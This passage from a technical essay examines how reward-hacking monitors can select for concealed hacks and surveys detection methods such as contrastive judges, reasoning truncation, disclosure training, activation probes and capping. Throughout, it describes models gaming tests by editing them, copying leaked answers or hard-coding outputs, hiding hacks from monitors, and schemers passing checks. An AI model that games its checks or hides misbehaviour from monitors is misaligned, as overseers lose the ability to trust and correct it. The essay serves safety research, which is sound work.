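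Now suppose a developer trains a new model on the surviving runs, collects new runs from it, and repeats the process. Suppose also that each round favours hacks two to one, perhaps because the developer keeps only runs that pass the tests, and hacks pass twice as often as honest attempts. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on, the ratio of concealed hacks to honest runs doubles every round. The ratio of open hacks to honest runs falls to a tenth of its previous value, because it doubles and then the filter removes 95% of the open hacks.

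| | Honest | Open hacks | Concealed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Five rounds, filter only | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Five rounds, hacks favoured, no filter | 22% | 62% | 16% |
| Five rounds, hacks favoured, with filter | 58% | 0% | 42% |

The filter alone barely changes the share of concealed hacks, however many rounds it runs, because it soon has nothing left to remove. That share grows only when something rewards hacking. In that case, the filter reduces the total from 78% of runs to 42%, but nearly all of the remaining hacks are concealed, so concealed hacks become much more common than they would have been without the filter.

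This happens even though the filter never raises the ratio of concealed hacks to honest runs, which is 32 to 45 after five rounds with or without the filter. Because the filter removes open hacks, concealed hacks and honest runs each make up a larger share of the next model's training data. The protection also doesn't last. After ten rounds, hacks make up 96% of runs with the filter and 99% without it.

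In practice, filtered data may carry more of the original behaviour than these numbers imply. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work in which researchers let one model learn to hack, removed the hacks from its transcripts and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still hacked and became misaligned. The essay suggests that the remaining transcripts may have passed on the first model's tendencies in a form that filters for visible hacks would miss.

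A developer who uses alarm counts to choose between finished models can make a similar mistake. Suppose version A produces open hacks in 5% of runs and concealed hacks in 0.5%, while version B produces open hacks in 0.5% and concealed hacks in 4%. With the same filter, A sets off ten times as many alarms as B. But hacks get past the filter in only 0.75% of A's runs, compared with about 4% of B's, so B is the worse choice.

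A filter that only blocks outputs does not create pressure to hide. That pressure arises when someone uses the filter's results to decide which training runs or model versions to keep. An ordinary log provides enough information to do this, so a filter can influence the next model even if it never changes the one it monitors.

### Retraining until the alarms stop

Developers who find misbehaviour often change the training and test again. Matt MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that whether this favours concealment depends on how they use the test result. He imagines a developer with many ideas for training an aligned model, one in ten of which works. The developer has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass it.

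If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects about 10% of the resulting models to be aligned, the same as without the test, because training will make the tiny change instead of fixing the problem. He offers this as an intuition, since nobody can be sure which change training will make. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and starts again with another idea, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing model is aligned. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so the chance is 50%.

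That is a large improvement on 10%, but the essay *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* draws a much more cautious conclusion from similar arithmetic. It concerns schemers, models that pursue their own goals while pretending to be aligned. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned ones ($A$), weak schemers that a monitor catches ($W$) and strong schemers that it misses ($S$). If training removes the weak schemers and does nothing else, the probability of a strong schemer becomes

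$$\frac{P(S)}{P(A)+P(S)}.$$

With invented probabilities of 60% for aligned models, 30% for weak schemers and 10% for strong ones, the probability of a strong schemer rises to 14%. The probability of an aligned model rises too, to 86%. Training might also turn would-be schemers into aligned models, and the essay uses a coefficient $R$ for this effect, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer does not rise as long as

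$$R \ge 1 + \frac{P(W)}{P(A)},$$

which is 1.5 in this example. The more candidate models the monitor catches, the higher the value of $R$ that training needs to reach. The essay suggests estimating $R$ by training against some monitors and testing with others whose blind spots seem unrelated, but concedes that the result might not hold in situations nobody measured. One commenter doubted that developers could find enough such monitors at present.

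The two essays disagree less than they appear to. In MacDermott's example, testing and redrawing reduces the chance of ending up with a misaligned model from 90% to 50%, but raises the chance of ending up with a misaligned model that passes the test from 9% to 50%. Redrawing is clearly better if the developer would otherwise release the first model whatever the test showed, but it adds risk if the developer would otherwise release nothing after a failed test.

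MacDermott's 50% also depends on each new idea having an independent chance of success. One reader objected that alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, either all ideas work or all fail, and a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way. The model that finally passes is then aligned only 10% of the time, the same as with no test. A pass on the first attempt would still mean a 50% chance that the model is aligned, so the number of failures before a pass is also evidence about alignment.

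Real developers also learn from each failure, which makes the process more like training against the test. MacDermott accepts that models can then fit the test too closely, but says that in ordinary machine learning this is a much smaller problem than with direct training. *Why “training against scheming” is hard* recommends holding back a very different set of test cases and using it only once, at the end. By that standard, a filter whose alarms guided the last several retraining attempts can no longer serve as the final check.

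A filter creates pressure to hide only if developers act on its alarms, and in most companies somebody will consult the filter.

### Resampling blocked outputs

Resampling does not change the model. If the model starts again from the same prompt with no record of the block, each attempt is an independent draw, and the user receives a random output from among those that pass the filter.

In the example of 1,000 runs, 924 outputs pass the filter, and 20 of those are concealed hacks. Resampling replaces the 76 blocked outputs with new ones in the same mix as the 924 that passed, so users receive between 21 and 22 concealed hacks on average instead of 20. This increase occurs even though the model has learned nothing from the filter.

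The effect is much larger when most attempts are hacks, as may happen on an impossible task. Suppose that 1,000 attempts include 90 honest admissions of failure, 880 open hacks and 30 concealed ones. If 164 attempts pass the filter, including all the concealed hacks, 18% of those that pass are concealed hacks, compared with 3% of the original attempts. In general, resampling divides the share of concealed hacks by the share of outputs that pass. If the software also rejects every attempt that fails the task's tests, it removes the honest admissions too. The remaining 74 attempts are all hacks, and 30 of them are concealed.

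An operator can limit this by capping the number of attempts and reporting failure when they run out. If the filter blocks nearly every output on a task, that is also a reason to have a person look at the task.

### Choosing the best of many samples

Resampling with a threshold treats all passing outputs alike. Many systems instead generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can produce reward hacking without any training.

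They compare picking the top-scoring output to the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated it most. Similarly, the top-scoring output tends to be one that the scoring system overrates, and the more outputs there are, the more likely one is to exploit an error in the score.

To analyse this, Khalaf and colleagues replace each score with its percentile $u$ among the model's outputs, from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ samples then has the probability density $n u^{n-1}$, and its average percentile is $n/(n+1)$. With one sample the average is 0.5, with ten it is 0.91 and with a hundred it is 0.99. If the real quality of an output with percentile $u$ is $r(u)$, the average quality of the selected output is

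$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

In an invented example, quality is given by $r(u) = u - u^{20}$. It rises with the score over most of the range but collapses near the top, where the score mostly rewards cheating. The average quality is then $n/(n+1) - n/(n+20)$.

| Samples $n$ | Average percentile of the score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
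| 10 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

The score keeps improving while quality peaks at four or five samples and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold. They prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, average quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. More samples eventually do harm only if real quality falls as the score approaches its maximum, although they describe the result as the inevitability of reward hacking.

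Their remedy, which they call hedging, is to stop selecting so hard. An algorithm named HedgeTune takes a set of outputs with both the cheap score and a trustworthy one, perhaps from a stronger model that would be too costly to use all the time. It then finds the value of $n$ at which the slope of average quality is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

In the invented example, the solution is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The same method can tune a softer rule that picks an output at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. At $\lambda=0$ the score doesn't affect the choice, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a higher score and staying near the model's normal behaviour.

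Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 answers from a small language model, using a score that was accurate except among the top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft rule gave roughly 10% higher quality than plain best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small scoring models on the preferences of a larger one, which they treated as the measure of true quality. Tuning again avoided the decline in quality in the cases where one occurred. When the score was always at odds with true quality, the best setting was to ignore it. The main obstacle to using hedging against concealment is the calibration set, because its trustworthy score would have to detect concealed hacks that the ordinary score misses.

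A filter risks favouring concealed hacks when software uses its score to rank outputs instead of only rejecting the suspicious ones. Suppose 2% of outputs are concealed hacks that always look cleaner to the filter than honest work. If the software picks the cleanest of ten outputs, it will choose a concealed hack 18% of the time. With a hundred outputs, this rises to 87%. Ranking would not favour concealed hacks if they looked no cleaner than honest work. A threshold gives no extra credit for looking exceptionally clean, so under simple resampling concealed hacks would stay at about 2% as long as few outputs triggered the filter.

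### An agent that meets a block

An agent that keeps working after a block can respond to it, because the refused action and any explanation stay in its context, the text it reads before each step. In MacDermott's example, Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so she stops passers-by and asks them to translate a phrase. Bob puts up a poster that announces the phrase and the prize, and the first person to see it looks up the translation. Alice's test works because nobody can prepare for it. A filter that resamples from a clean start is like Alice's test, while one that tells an agent what it blocked and why is closer to Bob's poster.

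An agent's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, analyse a procedure that puts a model's high-scoring answers into its context before it writes the next one. Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of the sources it learned from. The answers in the context shift the mixture towards the source most likely to produce such answers, so later attempts score better. A record of which actions a filter allowed could shift an agent's behaviour in a similar way, though Yu and colleagues studied the quality of answers, not evasion.

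Repeated attempts also help an agent that learns nothing from a block. At the 17% miss rate of Anthropic's auto-mode filter, an agent that made three independent harmful attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time. The true rate could be much lower, because blocked agents are instructed to look for a safer path and many presumably do. It could also be higher if agents can work out from the explanation which wording or command to avoid.

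For an agent trying to finish a task, the payoffs from the training example become the value of finishing by a forbidden method ($H$), the value of what it can achieve honestly ($h$), and the time and progress it loses when the filter blocks it ($L$). If $L$ is small and $h$ is close to zero, another forbidden attempt may look worthwhile. A capable agent could work this out within a single session, or even before the first block if its instructions told it about the filter.

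A filter can therefore cause concealment in this way even if nobody trains on its verdicts. How much depends on what happens after the filter triggers. Ending the session at the first block stops the agent from adapting within it, but also abandons honest work after every false alarm. Silently logging the flagged action gives the agent no block to react to, but lets the action go ahead.

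## Tests of filters that read text and actions

A filter that reads only an agent's final output often lacks the information needed to recognise a hack. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that met a user's requirement by changing a timeout instead of optimising the code. A new timeout is an ordinary line in a settings file. It counts as a hack here only because of what the user wanted, which a filter can't work out from the file alone.

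Exploits can also depend on a flaw in the checker. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models against a maths checker that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The models learned to work through a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. A filter without information about the flaw would probably classify the minus sign as an accidental error.

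Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that fixed output filters cannot reliably separate such exploits from real work, and that monitoring has to follow what the agent does in its environment. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor that read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions caught more hacks than one that read only the actions. But reasoning text can also look innocent during a hack, which is why several of the methods below exist.

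### Comparing actions with a trusted baseline

A filter can judge actions without any description of cheating if it has an example of acceptable behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using small agents in simulations, not language models. In one simulation, an agent drives a car joining a motorway and is rewarded for the average speed of traffic, a stand-in for short journeys. Small models learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast and left the passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, and found four among the nine flawed rewards they tried.

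Their detector compares an unknown policy (the rule by which an agent chooses actions) with a trusted one whose performance a person has checked. At regular intervals in a run, it takes the probabilities $P$ that the unknown policy gives to each possible action, and the probabilities $Q$ that the trusted policy gives in the same situation. One of its measures of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

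$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where KL is the divergence that developers also use to track drift in training. The result is 0 if the two policies would act identically and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if they would never choose the same action. If one policy brakes with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%, it is 0.37.

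The table gives the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is chance. The middle column uses the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over a run. The right-hand column uses the difference between the largest and smallest values of a similar measure, the Hellinger distance.

| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Average divergence | Range of distance |
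|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of journey time | 53% | 71% |
| Traffic at a bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic policy, political cost left out | 45% | 88% |

The average was nearly useless for the car that stops on the slip road and for the epidemic. The range did much better on both, perhaps because a policy that departs from the baseline at only a few moments can look ordinary on average. An operator would have to choose between these statistics before knowing which hack to expect. Each row is based on only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are rough.

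The need for a baseline is a bigger obstacle. A large distance shows that a policy behaves differently from the trusted one, but a better policy also behaves differently. Pan and colleagues used a small or medium-sized agent as the baseline because such agents did reasonably well without hacking. A new language model that fixes a bug its predecessor could not fix might look as unusual as one that rewrites the test. The operator would also have to run the trusted model in every situation the agent reaches and compare commands that agents can write in many equivalent ways. Even then, the score describes a policy over several runs, so it doesn't identify which run to block.

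### Showing a judge several trajectories at once

Deshpande and colleagues have a judge compare runs with each other instead of using a trusted model. Their benchmark, TRACE (Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments), contains 517 coding trajectories averaging about 26 messages each. Of these, 249 are honest, and the others contain hacks from 54 categories, including edited tests, code padded with comments and misuse of a debugger. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, with instructions to make the hacks subtle and let them emerge gradually. Three software engineers then reviewed the trajectories and accepted about 81%.

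In the ordinary test, a judge model reads one trajectory and decides whether it contains a hack. In the contrastive test, it reads a cluster of five or ten, some honest and some hacked. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single trajectories and 63% on clusters. These are macro F1 scores, although Deshpande and colleagues call them detection rates and sometimes describe them as the share of hacks found, which is recall. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hacks and honest runs.

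On this mix of trajectories, flipping a coin would score about 50%. A judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught about 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught about 35%. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged single trajectories, every flag it raised was correct, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it was given ten trajectories at a time, the largest gain of any judge.

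Judges were much better at naming hacks with a recognisable form, such as edited tests, than hacks that depend on purpose and context, such as leaked information or misused tools. Their scores for naming the right category were mostly between 0.6 and 0.95 for the first kind, but fell to between 0 and 0.4 for the second. The human reviewers did well on both.

Deshpande and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that judges often cleared a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. Judges also tended to trust an agent that admitted weaknesses in its code, and they dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. The successful explanations usually quoted the suspicious code and worked out its effect, for instance that a test would always pass because it compared a value with itself. These findings support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from its auto-mode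 classifier.

Three runs of the same judge agreed on about 90% of verdicts. A filter with fixed parameters can therefore give different verdicts on the same case, which would help an agent that resubmits a blocked action.

It's less clear how well clusters would work on live traffic. Judges identified hacks more accurately when more of the cluster was honest, but the lowest share of hacks in the tests was 10%. If one run in a thousand is a hack, 99% of clusters of ten contain none. In those clusters, a judge that looks for the odd one out might pick an honest run, and the benchmark does not measure how often this would happen. Contrastive review also needs finished trajectories, so it suits a daily check of logs better than deciding whether to allow a command.

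### Measuring how early the reward is secure

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also call their method TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, but it is unrelated to the benchmark. It is based on the idea that a hack usually takes less work than solving the task, so a model that hacks can secure its reward long before its written reasoning ends.

To test this, an operator cuts the chain of thought at several points, makes the model answer immediately from each one, and checks whether the answer would earn the proxy reward $\tilde{r}$. In maths, Wang, Joshi and colleagues draw five answers at each cut and average their rewards. The score is the area under the resulting curve,

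$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde{r} \mid \text{first fraction } p \text{ of the reasoning}\bigr]\,dp.$$

Suppose an honest run has the answer only after 80% of its reasoning, while a hacked run can produce a leaked answer after 10%. If each run always fails before its point and always succeeds after it, the honest run scores 0.2 and the hacked run 0.9. The method flags a run if its score exceeds the same model's average before reinforcement learning.

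In one experiment, the researchers disguised the correct answer to each maths problem as the problem's ID number. Small Qwen models learned to copy it while writing out what looked like a normal solution. In one transcript, the model reached a wrong intermediate result and switched to the leaked answer at the end. The researchers labelled a run as a hack if the model failed when they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. On a three-billion-parameter model, the method reached an F1 score of nearly 1, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On programming problems with a leaked solution, the method scored about 0.6, and a model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

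These reasoning monitors were much weaker than current leading models. A stronger one would probably do better, but it would still have little to read when a hack consists of copying a number. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that hacks were harder to detect from the reasoning when the model could simply copy the answer. When they replaced the plain answer with a short calculation, the large monitor did catch the hacks, because the model's working appeared in its reasoning.

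Using truncation as a filter requires a way to restart the model from partial reasoning, computing time for many extra answers, and a proxy reward to check them against. A coding project may have tests that can serve as the reward, but a business plan has nothing comparable. The method also cannot work on a model that writes no reasoning, and one of the models learned to skip its reasoning. False alarms are likely on easy problems, where a model that isn't hacking may reach the answer early and keep writing. If the model already hacked before reinforcement learning, the threshold will be too high and the method will miss hacks.

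The method depends less on a list of known hacks than a judge does. In a mixed training set where about a quarter of the problems leaked their answers, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It identified the ID numbers as the loophole. When they grouped the responses by a reasoning monitor's verdicts instead, the language model did not find the loophole. The researchers had planted this simple loophole themselves, and they expect real ones to be harder to extract.

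They also expect the score to stop working if developers penalise it in training. Models might then learn hacks that earn the reward only once the reasoning is complete. Nobody had tested this prediction at the time.

### Training a model to disclose its hacks

Reasoning would be easier to monitor if models described their hacking in it. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to do this before it learned to hack. They used multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A.

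When the model followed a cue without mentioning it, Turpin and colleagues had another language model rewrite the reasoning to say that the cue had decided the answer. They trained Llama on these rewritten examples for two kinds of cue. They then ran reinforcement learning with seven kinds, and rewarded the wrong answer whenever a cue was present. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on a model without this earlier training and on one first trained to ignore cues.

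Their main measure is the share of all responses that are undetected hacks:

$$\text{undetected hacks} = (1 - \text{disclosure rate}) \times \text{rate of following the cue}.$$

The results after reinforcement learning, for cues that did not appear in the disclosure training, were as follows.

| Preparation | Follows the cue | Discloses it | Undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at least 99% | 11% | 88% |
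| Training to ignore cues | at least 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to disclose cues | at least 99% | 94% | 6% |

Disclosure training did not reduce hacking. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cue almost every time, and only the model trained to disclose cues left evidence a monitor could detect. Before reinforcement learning, undetected hacks made up 2.5% of responses from the model trained to ignore cues and 6% from the one trained to disclose them. A developer who stopped testing at that point would have preferred the model trained to ignore cues, which later concealed nearly all its hacks.

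After reinforcement learning, the disclosure-trained model scored 63% on questions without cues, slightly below the unprepared model's 65%. The figure for undetected hacks counts only misses. It excludes the false alarms a filter would raise if a model claimed to follow cues that had not influenced it.

Disclosure also did not reduce the model's reward in this experiment, because the reward depended only on the final answer. In deployment, if a filter blocked every admitted hack, disclosure would hinder an agent that kept trying to finish its task. If developers then trained on the outcomes, the 94% figure might not hold.

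Confessions are meant to avoid this conflict by separating the admission from the task. In a design by Joglekar and colleagues (December 2025), described in a survey by Wang and colleagues, the model finishes its work and then writes a separate report on how it behaved. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so an admission does not lower the reward for the task. Wang and colleagues describe the confessions as reliable but give no figures. A filter can use a confession only after the agent has acted, and the confession can cover only what the model recognises as a violation.

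With both methods, only the reading happens at inference, where a fixed filter checks the reasoning or the report for an admission.

### Hacks that a weak monitor misses

In most of these experiments, the model had been taught or instructed to hack. For a more natural sample, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and did not encourage it to cheat. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed the wrong tests. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a weak monitor, read the reasoning from about 5,000 attempts and missed 432 possible hacks. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the reasoning behind each of these from 0, if the model hid any awareness of the wrong tests, to 4, if it stated that awareness clearly.

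Opus gave 76 of them, or 18%, the top rating, so the weak monitor had missed evidence that was there, and a better monitor would help with those. Another 130, or 30%, received a 0 or a 1, so even the stronger model found little in the text. A low rating doesn't prove deliberate concealment, since a model that mistook a wrong test for part of the specification would have nothing to disclose.

The prompt strongly affected how many hacks the weak monitor caught. When the instructions encouraged hard-coded answers, 23.1% of solutions were hacks and the monitor caught 93.7% of them. When the instructions were to study the examples carefully and work out what they required, 3.7% of solutions were hacks and the monitor caught 41.7% of them. Undetected hacks made up about 1.5% of solutions under the first prompt and 2.2% under the second. These results suggest that recall measured on provoked hacks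 can greatly overstate recall on unprompted ones.

Training on missed hacks made later hacks harder to catch. After Qwen was fine-tuned on the 130 most secretive examples, the monitor caught 34% of its hacks, down from 50%. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a prompt that told the model not to mention inconsistencies in the tests, and removed the prompt afterwards. This time the monitor caught 59%, perhaps because the model had learned to associate silence with that instruction. These results come from one model and 164 problems, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

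Models may also differ in how well they conceal misbehaviour on request. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025) instructed models to hide a secret goal, and detection fell sharply for some models but held up for others.

### Hacks that nobody has catalogued

Researchers wrote, planted or knew how to recognise every hack behind these catch rates. In their survey, Wang and colleagues compare unknown hacks to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that attackers can use before defenders know about them. They argue that if a set of known hacks became a standard benchmark, developers would tune their filters to past exploits and miss new ones, so Goodhart's law would apply to the benchmark as well as to the reward.

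Some evidence supports this worry. Yang and colleagues' small monitor missed more unseen specification gaming after training on their full collection of examples than before. A fixed set can still reveal weakness, and GPT-5.2's score on single trajectories is a good reason not to rely on that kind of judge alone. A high score would be harder to interpret because it might reflect familiarity with the listed hacks.

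Researchers can test for this by leaving whole categories out of a filter's or model's training. Turpin and colleagues left some kinds of cue out of their disclosure training. Before reinforcement learning, Llama disclosed 54% of the cues it followed from the kinds included in that training and 43% from the kinds left out. The drop is modest, but all seven kinds came from earlier research on the same question and may have a lot in common.

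The survey recommends training "hacker models" that keep producing new exploits to test detectors against. This would make the tests harder to memorise, but they would still measure a filter's recall only on exploits that the hacker models could find. To estimate recall on real traffic, an operator would need people to examine a random sample of unflagged runs. If missed hacks were rare, the reviewers might have to read tens of thousands of runs before reaching one, and they might not recognise it.

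## Tests of filters that read a model's internal activations

Text filters do worst on hacks that leave little trace in the transcript, but a filter that reads activations may catch some of these. Only someone who runs the model can use such a filter, so it isn't available to customers of a closed model.

### How a probe works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer receives a list of several thousand numbers, adds its own contribution and passes the list on. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. If $h_t$ is the list at token $t$ in a chosen layer, a linear probe computes

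$$s_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h_t + b)}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number and $b$ is a constant. To find them, researchers record activations on labelled examples, such as sentences in which an agent plans a hack and sentences in which it doesn't, and fit a logistic regression. The model itself stays as it was. In use, the probe gives every token a score between 0 and 1 as the model writes it.

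A simpler method needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activations over the honest examples from the average over the hacking ones:

$$v = \mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}.$$

Once $v$ is scaled to length 1, a new token's score is its projection, $p_t = v^{\top}h_t$, which measures how far its activations lie in that direction. Suppose each token had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in hacks and (1, 1) in honest text. The difference is (2, 0), so the scaled $v$ is (1, 0). A new token with activations (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5. The 4 doesn't affect the projection because the second activation has the same average in both groups. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, uses this difference-in-means method as a baseline alongside logistic regression.

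A filter also has to combine many token scores into one decision. Averaging over the whole response can dilute a brief signal. Taking the maximum catches a single spike but makes false alarms more likely on longer responses.

### Models fine-tuned to hack

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested probes on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They gave each model adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change its behaviour. They trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way they are scored.

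Before applying a probe, they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder. One activation usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. The autoencoder learns to rewrite them as a list of more interpretable features, here 8,000, with only a few active at any token, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Wilhelm and colleagues compressed the features further and trained a logistic regression on the result for each of the model's last four layers. The final score averages the probabilities over the tokens $\mathcal{T}$ and then over the layers $\mathcal{L}$:

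$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} s_{t,\ell}.$$

The filter flags a response if this reaches 0.5.

To test generalisation, the researchers trained more adapters on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples and kept these adapters out of the filter's training. The table gives F1 scores for the filter's verdicts, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers.

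| Hacking examples in the adapter's training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

High F1 scores like these are easier to reach when hacks are common. If 80% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a filter that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

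The training labels are a bigger worry because they record whether the hacking adapter or the ordinary one was running, not whether a particular answer was a hack. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style or the length of its answers, and the classifier may have learned some of those differences. The average score rose with the share of hacking examples, but that could happen whether the classifier was detecting hacks or other effects of fine-tuning. An operator with a single deployed model needs to separate its hacks from its honest runs, and effects of fine-tuning that appear in both would not help.

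The timing of the signal depended on the model. In Llama, the score was high early in the reasoning and then declined, whereas in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, the score rose late when the adapter had been trained on few hacking examples and was flatter when it had been trained on many. Only Llama's pattern fits well with Wilhelm and colleagues' conclusion that the signal often emerges early. An operator hoping to stop a hack after the first few dozen tokens would have to check the timing for each model.

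Wilhelm and colleagues also compared direct answers with reasoning of about 64 to 512 tokens. For adapters with 5% or 10% hacking examples, reasoning tended to raise the average score in Llama and Falcon, while in Qwen the effect was weaker or negative. The effect faded at 50% and 90%, where the score was already high. The ordinary adapter's score stayed low throughout. The researchers describe this as a correlation. More reasoning may lead to more hacking, or it may only make the same tendency easier to detect.

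### Spikes before a hack

Agents work for much longer than 512 tokens, and operators worry about models that start hacking without being taught to. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied the open model Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench's coding tasks. Its 103 transcripts run up to 120 turns, and the model hacked successfully in 42 of them.

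A judge model labelled each sentence-length segment of the transcripts as hacking or not. Its F1 score against human labels was 0.784, or about 55 false or missing labels for every 100 correct ones. In some segments labelled as hacking, the model that wrote the transcript was only considering a hack, which it sometimes went on to reject. Averaging over many segments evens out random errors, but this kind of error could make a probe react when a model considers a hack as well as when it decides to use one.

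The judge also labelled segments in the hacked transcripts where the model declined to hack, for instance by choosing to submit an honest solution that would fail. For each class $C$ of segment, Meek and colleagues calculated

$$v_C = \frac{1}{|R_C|}\sum_{r\in R_C}\bigl[\mu_r(C)-\mu_r(\text{not }C)\bigr],$$

where $R_C$ is the set of training transcripts that contain the class and $\mu_r$ is an average within transcript $r$. Comparing segments of the same transcript removes differences between tasks. They then scaled the hacking and declining directions to equal length and subtracted the second from the first to get the final direction, $u$. Models tend to hack or decline just before they act, so the two directions overlap, and the subtraction removes the common part. When they translated $u$ back into vocabulary, the hacking end gave words such as "trick" and "disguised", and the other end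 gave Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct".

The projection onto $u$ fluctuated strongly before a hack, which suggested that brief spikes predict hacking better than a lasting rise in the average. In a test of this idea, the maximum projection over the last stretch of reasoning before each tool call consistently gave more information than the mean about whether the next edit would be a hack. Pan and colleagues saw something similar in their traffic and epidemic simulations, where the range of a distance could reveal a hack when its average did not.

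The labels for hacking edits cover only the 42 hacked transcripts, so the comparison shows that spikes help predict when a hacking run will hack, but not how often an honest run of 120 turns would produce a spike just as high. An operator would need that rate to set a threshold.

### Capping the activations

Meek and colleagues used the direction to intervene as well as to monitor. Their method, activation capping, comes from Lu and colleagues (2026). If a token's projection $p_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software subtracts the excess:

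$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - \max(0,\,p_t-\tau)\,u.$$

Capping with a threshold of 5 moves a token at 8 back to 5 and leaves a token at 3 unchanged. The older method, activation addition, shifts every token by the same amount, whether or not the model is near a hack, so capping should disturb honest work less.

They tested both on 30 tasks, each with an impossible version and the original, solvable one. They ran every version twice, so each percentage below is based on 60 runs. An honest submission is one that follows the specification even though it will fail the tests.

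| Intervention | Hacks on impossible tasks | Honest submissions | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant shift of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Capping nearly eliminated hacking without a measurable loss of ability, although 60 runs are too few to reliably detect a loss of several percentage points. But the constant shift did just as well, so these results don't show the expected advantage of capping. A vector trained directly to make honest statements more likely also reduced hacking to zero when added at a constant strength, and the model then solved 82% of the original tasks.

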